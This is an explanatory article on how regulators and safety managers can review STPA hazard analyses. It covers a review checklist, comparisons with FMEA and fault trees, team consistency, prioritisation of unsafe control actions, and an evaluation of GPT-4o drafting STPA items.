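The person who accepts or rejects a finished hazard analysis, such as a regulator, a customer or a company's safety manager, usually didn't carry it out. These reviewers have little official help. Thomas (2021), in *Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC*, reports that staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had no guidance for reviewing an STPA and no criteria for judging whether the analysts were competent.

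### A checklist for the reviewer

The order of these checks matters because early errors carry into later steps. A command missing from the drawing will also be missing from the unsafe control actions, the workload estimate and the recommendations.

1. Every command has feedback. For each downward arrow, the reviewer asks how the controller learns what happened and what it needs to know before the next command. *Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations based on STPA*, which covers air taxi flights between London and Silverstone, identified a gap of this kind. Air traffic controllers clear an air taxi to continue, but have no means of knowing that another aircraft has left its planned route.
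2. Every responsibility has a command. The reviewer asks which command the controller would use to meet it. "Monitor" isn't a command.
3. The analysts have examined every supervisor command. A supervisor with six commands needs entries in 24 places, one for each way a command can be unsafe, and any "not applicable" needs a reason. The reviewer should also compare the list with the supervisor's real screen, because a button that isn't on the list has escaped the analysis.
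4. Each grouping states its criterion, such as level of decision or coupling. If it uses a count of situations, it also lists the variables behind the count.
5. Workload figures cover simultaneous failures. They should name the events that could affect many vehicles at once, as the San Francisco blackout did, and give the load for the worst one.
6. Each recommendation traces to a scenario. The reviewer can follow a few recommendations back to their scenarios and a few scenarios forward to their recommendations. Somebody must also be able to test each recommendation. One air taxi requirement tells an aerodrome to check its feedback systems every "x sec (to be confirmed)", which is untestable until somebody chooses x.

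Failing any of the first three checks is a good reason to send the whole analysis back. The analysts can usually fix other failures without starting again.

### Does STPA find more than older methods?

Leveson and Thomas say that in comparisons with older methods, STPA found every scenario the others found and many more, in less time. The main alternatives are fault trees, which work back from an accident, and failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), which examines how each part could fail and what would follow.

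Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, compared all three methods with 21 students at the University of Stuttgart. Three groups of seven each used every method once, on a different system each time: train doors, anti-lock brakes, and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. They had two hours of training per method and two hours for each analysis. The averages were:

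| Method | Share of all software safety requirements reported | Share of requirement types covered | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 |
| Fault trees | 23% | 40% | 88 |

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first column "recall", but the three shares add up to 100%. That would happen if they counted a requirement once for each method that found it, so the column mostly shows which groups wrote the longest lists and can't show whether STPA found everything the others did. In the second column, the STPA groups missed about three in ten of the types that the methods found between them, which suggests that STPA didn't find everything the others did.

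STPA also took the longest, although its groups produced 36% more requirements than the FMEA groups in 23% more time. The STPA groups were close to the two-hour limit and may have run out of time. The results come from nine group reports by beginners. The experiment also isn't fully independent, because Abdulkhaleq and Wagner have written a paper on STPA with Leveson.

Other comparisons are mixed. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues applied FMEA and STPA to the same forward collision avoidance system for cars and got similar results. *Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations based on STPA* cites several studies in which STPA found all the causes that older methods found. It also cites one on a collision avoidance system in which STPA found more software errors and FMEA found more component failures. According to *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761*, a 2014 post on a safety mailing list, Daniel Jackson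 of MIT used Alloy, a tool for checking logical models of software, on an example from Leveson's book and found problems that STPA had missed.

In *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks*, McCormack, Read and Hulme scored four methods against a benchmark analysis of a hypothetical lifting-and-handling job. STPA had the highest hit rate and the second-lowest false-alarm rate. But only one analyst applied each method, so STPA's result could be due to its analyst's skill as much as to the method.

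There is fairly good evidence that STPA finds software and interaction problems that other methods miss, but it is doubtful that STPA finds everything they do. If a system has hardware that can fail dangerously, a reviewer can reasonably ask for an FMEA as well.

### Results that depend on the analyst

Two analysts can draw different control structures for the same system and then find different hazards. Even analysts who repeat their own analysis later show only weak to moderate agreement with their earlier results.

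The usual response to concerns about an analysis's quality is to use a team. Thomas describes workshops in which NRC staff, in random groups of two to eight, used STPA to analyse two real nuclear systems. They didn't know that the designs contained flaws that professional teams had missed. Every group found real flaws, and groups of about four or more gave the most consistent results. These results are encouraging, but Thomas co-wrote the STPA handbook and the workshops had no comparison groups using another method. Both systems had known flaws, so the workshops also couldn't show how often analysts using STPA report flaws in a sound design.

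Dallat and Salmon, in *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, found the same benefit from teams using a related method. Individuals did poorly, but their pooled results were much better. Experts also judged that some of the "false alarms" might be real risks, which is a reason to be careful with any benchmark-based score.

If the stakes justify paying for two separate teams, the overlap between their results gives a rough estimate of how many scenarios both missed. Suppose one team finds 60 scenarios, the other finds 50, and 30 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's scenarios, so it probably found about half of all there are, which puts the total at 60 × 50 / 30 = 100. The teams have found 80 different scenarios, which leaves about 20. The number missed is probably higher, because a scenario that is hard for one team to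 see is usually hard for the other.

### No probabilities

STPA gives no probabilities, so a reviewer can't tell whether a scenario will happen every week or once in a thousand years. Its defenders argue that an invented number would be worse than none. This argument is good for software, which has no natural failure rate, but weaker for events that companies can count, such as lost radio links.

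NRC staff who discussed STPA with Thomas saw it as a complement to probabilistic risk assessment, the nuclear industry's usual way of estimating the chance of an accident. These assessments generally represent a typical state of the plant and have handled software very simply. STPA can add unusual states in which nothing is counted as failed, and show where one cause could defeat several safeguards. A reviewer who needs a number can therefore ask for frequencies where data exist and require the analysis to label the rest as unknown.

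### A static picture of a changing system

Harel (2026), in *STPD*, criticises STPA for assuming that engineers can identify most hazardous scenarios during design. In a system with many controllers, the number of possible states grows exponentially, AI components change their behaviour, and different parts can assess the situation differently. Harel proposes that designers define a limited set of operating scenarios and have the system check continuously that all its parts are following the same one. If the system can't determine which scenario applies, it switches to a mode that allows only cautious actions.

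One of Harel's examples is a 2001 incident in Kandahar, in which a GPS unit reset after a battery change and replaced the target's coordinates with its own. The incident is a weak argument against design-time analysis, because an analyst could have found the problem in advance by asking when it would be unsafe to send coordinates. Waymo's confirmation check at dead traffic lights is a better example, because it suited a small fleet but became dangerous as the fleet grew.

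Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, offer a partial reply. They treat the software that makes changes as another controller, with its own unsafe control actions, and sort the changes into four types:

| Type | What the system may change | What an analyst can do in advance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing that affects safety | Confirm that this is true |
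| I | It picks from a fixed list of options that are safe in all conditions | Check every option |
| II | It picks from a fixed list of options that are safe only in some conditions | Check the options and how the system tests the conditions |
| III | It can create options that nobody has checked | Analyse how the system judges a new option while running |

Suppose the survey drones' planner can change how far apart the drones fly. If it chooses between 50 and 100 metres, and both are always safe, the change is type I. If 50 metres is safe only in light wind, the change is type II, and the analyst must check how the planner measures wind. If the planner can learn any distance from experience, the change is type III, and Harel's objection still largely applies.

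The types don't cover changes that people make, such as adding vehicles or giving a supervisor more work. For those changes, the analysis should list its assumptions and what would trigger a review, for example "repeat the workload estimate if the fleet exceeds 50 haulers".

### Thousands of results

A large analysis can produce more results than anyone can use. Chen, El Badaoui and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Framework for the Management of STPA Requirements*, say that an STPA of something like helicopter operations can yield a few thousand requirements. Even a small system with 20 commands can have 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios, if each command can go wrong in all four ways and each way has four kinds of cause. Reading those scenarios at 20 minutes each would take nearly three working weeks.

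The air taxi project, a collaboration between the University of Warwick and the UK's Civil Aviation Authority, found 317 unsafe control actions. El Badaoui, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Structured Framework for Prioritizing Unsafe Control Actions in STPA*, ranked them as follows:

1. Stakeholders ranked 20 possible outcomes, from total loss of life (20 points) to a slightly degraded mission (1 point). Each unsafe control action takes the points of its worst outcome.
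2. The analysts multiplied those points by a weight for the controller's height in the control structure, from 6 for the regulator to 1 for the pilot.
3. Experts scored each unsafe control action on how much it would disrupt operations, how critical it was, how hard it was to detect, how many other organisations it would affect, and whether existing rules already dealt with it.
4. A computer varied those scores by up to 10% at random, 1,000 times, and averaged the resulting rankings, with a penalty for unstable ones.
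5. A grid combined the results of steps 2 and 4 into five levels of priority.

The analysts looked for causes of only the 110 high-priority unsafe control actions, and found 377 causes and 432 requirements. Chen and colleagues then ranked the requirements by multiplying each one's score by the priority of the unsafe control action it addressed. The type of remedy counted for 40% of the score, a gap in existing rules for 30%, and time and cost for 15% each. Among the types of remedy, removing a cause through design scored highest, and training and signs scored lowest.

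Merging duplicates cut the list to 202 requirements. The final list had 124 high-priority requirements, 56 of which are missing from existing rules. Twenty-seven of the missing requirements also apply to helicopters, so the regulator can act on them before any air taxi flies.

The weight for height is the weakest part of the method. These are three of the published examples:

| Unsafe control action | Severity | Weight | Product |
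|---|---|---|---|
| The pilot requests landing too late, descending to a busy aerodrome in poor visibility | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| The regulator gives an approval weeks late for a scheduled flight | 4 | 6 | 24 |
| The vertiport gives no safety instructions to inexperienced passengers | 7 | 4 | 28 |

On this measure, late paperwork ranks above a command that could kill everyone on board. The expert scores corrected the order in the final grid, but the pilot's commands still start with a lower weight. El Badaoui and colleagues argue that a regulator's mistake can affect every operator at once, but admit that the weight may misrepresent the influence of particular commands. A drone or ship supervisor's commands would also start with a lower weight in any diagram that includes managers and regulators. The reviewer should therefore ask to see every supervisor command that the ranking set aside.

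In the vertiport example, the analysts counted only lost customers and business as consequences of the vertiport's omission, but they linked a similar omission, an operator giving no safety briefing, to possible deaths. Scoring the vertiport's omission the same way would have raised the product of its scores from 28 to as much as 80.

Randomly varying the scores doesn't remove the experts' subjectivity either. Two experts ranked the same pair of unsafe control actions in opposite orders. On a scale from 1 to 3, experts who disagree differ by at least a whole point, while a 10% change to a score of 2 is only 0.2. It would be more informative to run the ranking separately with each expert's scores and discuss the items whose rank changes most.

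### Language-model tools

Language models can draft unsafe control actions and scenarios quickly. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the losses, the hazards and a picture of the control structure for an aircraft brake system. People familiar with STPA rated 39 of its 50 unsafe control actions as correct and useful, 6 as correct but useless, and 5 as wrong. For loss scenarios, the score was 49 out of 50.

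The second score is far too high. The prompt included hazards from other systems, and 22 of the 50 scenarios were about those hazards, including one in which a satellite fails to collect data. The judges marked all 22 correct and useful, but at most 27 of the 50 scenarios are useful for the brakes. Several published examples are also simple component failures, such as a wing failing, which an FMEA would find anyway.

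The model did better at checking links. Given 75 pairs of hazards and losses from the STPA handbook, it found every link that Leveson and Thomas had marked. It also suggested extra links, some of them wrong, but at least one that the handbook should have included. The tool is well suited to this task because a person can check a suggested link in seconds.

Earlier tests that Raeisdanaei and colleagues cite found about half of the output correct, or less. Models have improved a great deal since GPT-4o, so these scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. The experiment also measured only how much of the output was good, while a reviewer mainly needs to know what is missing. The handbook is public, so the model may have seen the brake example in training. A fairer test would use an unpublished system with known flaws, as the NRC workshops did, and count how many of those flaws the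 model finds.

Teams should write their own list before they see the model's. If they start from its draft, they may only correct the items it includes and overlook missing ones.

### Testing the assumptions

NRC staff told Thomas that separate evidence is needed to show that the finished system meets the requirements from an analysis. The staff also saw loss scenarios as a source of test cases for validating control rooms.

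Suppose an analysis assumes that a drone operator deals with an urgent plan within 20 seconds, even while another drone needs help. A team can test this assumption in a simulator by agreeing on what counts as a failure, then staging the situation unannounced during ordinary work. If operators succeed in all of n independent trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. Thirty successes in a row therefore rule out only failure rates above about 10%, and ruling out rates above 1% takes about 300 successes in a row.

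Operating data can test workload assumptions, such as whether requests arrive independently, as most queueing estimates assume. If they do, and the average rate is steady, the variance of the number of requests per minute is about equal to the mean. If a fleet averages 4 requests a minute with a variance of 40, its requests are bunched and the estimated waits are too short. The counts should come from the same hour on similar days, because a daily rush also raises the variance.

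Engineers can also use logs to check who has authority over a machine. The analysts assumed that each hauler in the quarry has exactly one controller. To test this, engineers could record the mode inside the hauler and compare it, second by second, with Fleet Control's record. Any disagreement shows that the assumption failed, even if nobody was near the hauler at the time. The log may also contain commands missing from the drawing, such as a technician's restart from a laptop, which the analysts then need to add and examine like the others.
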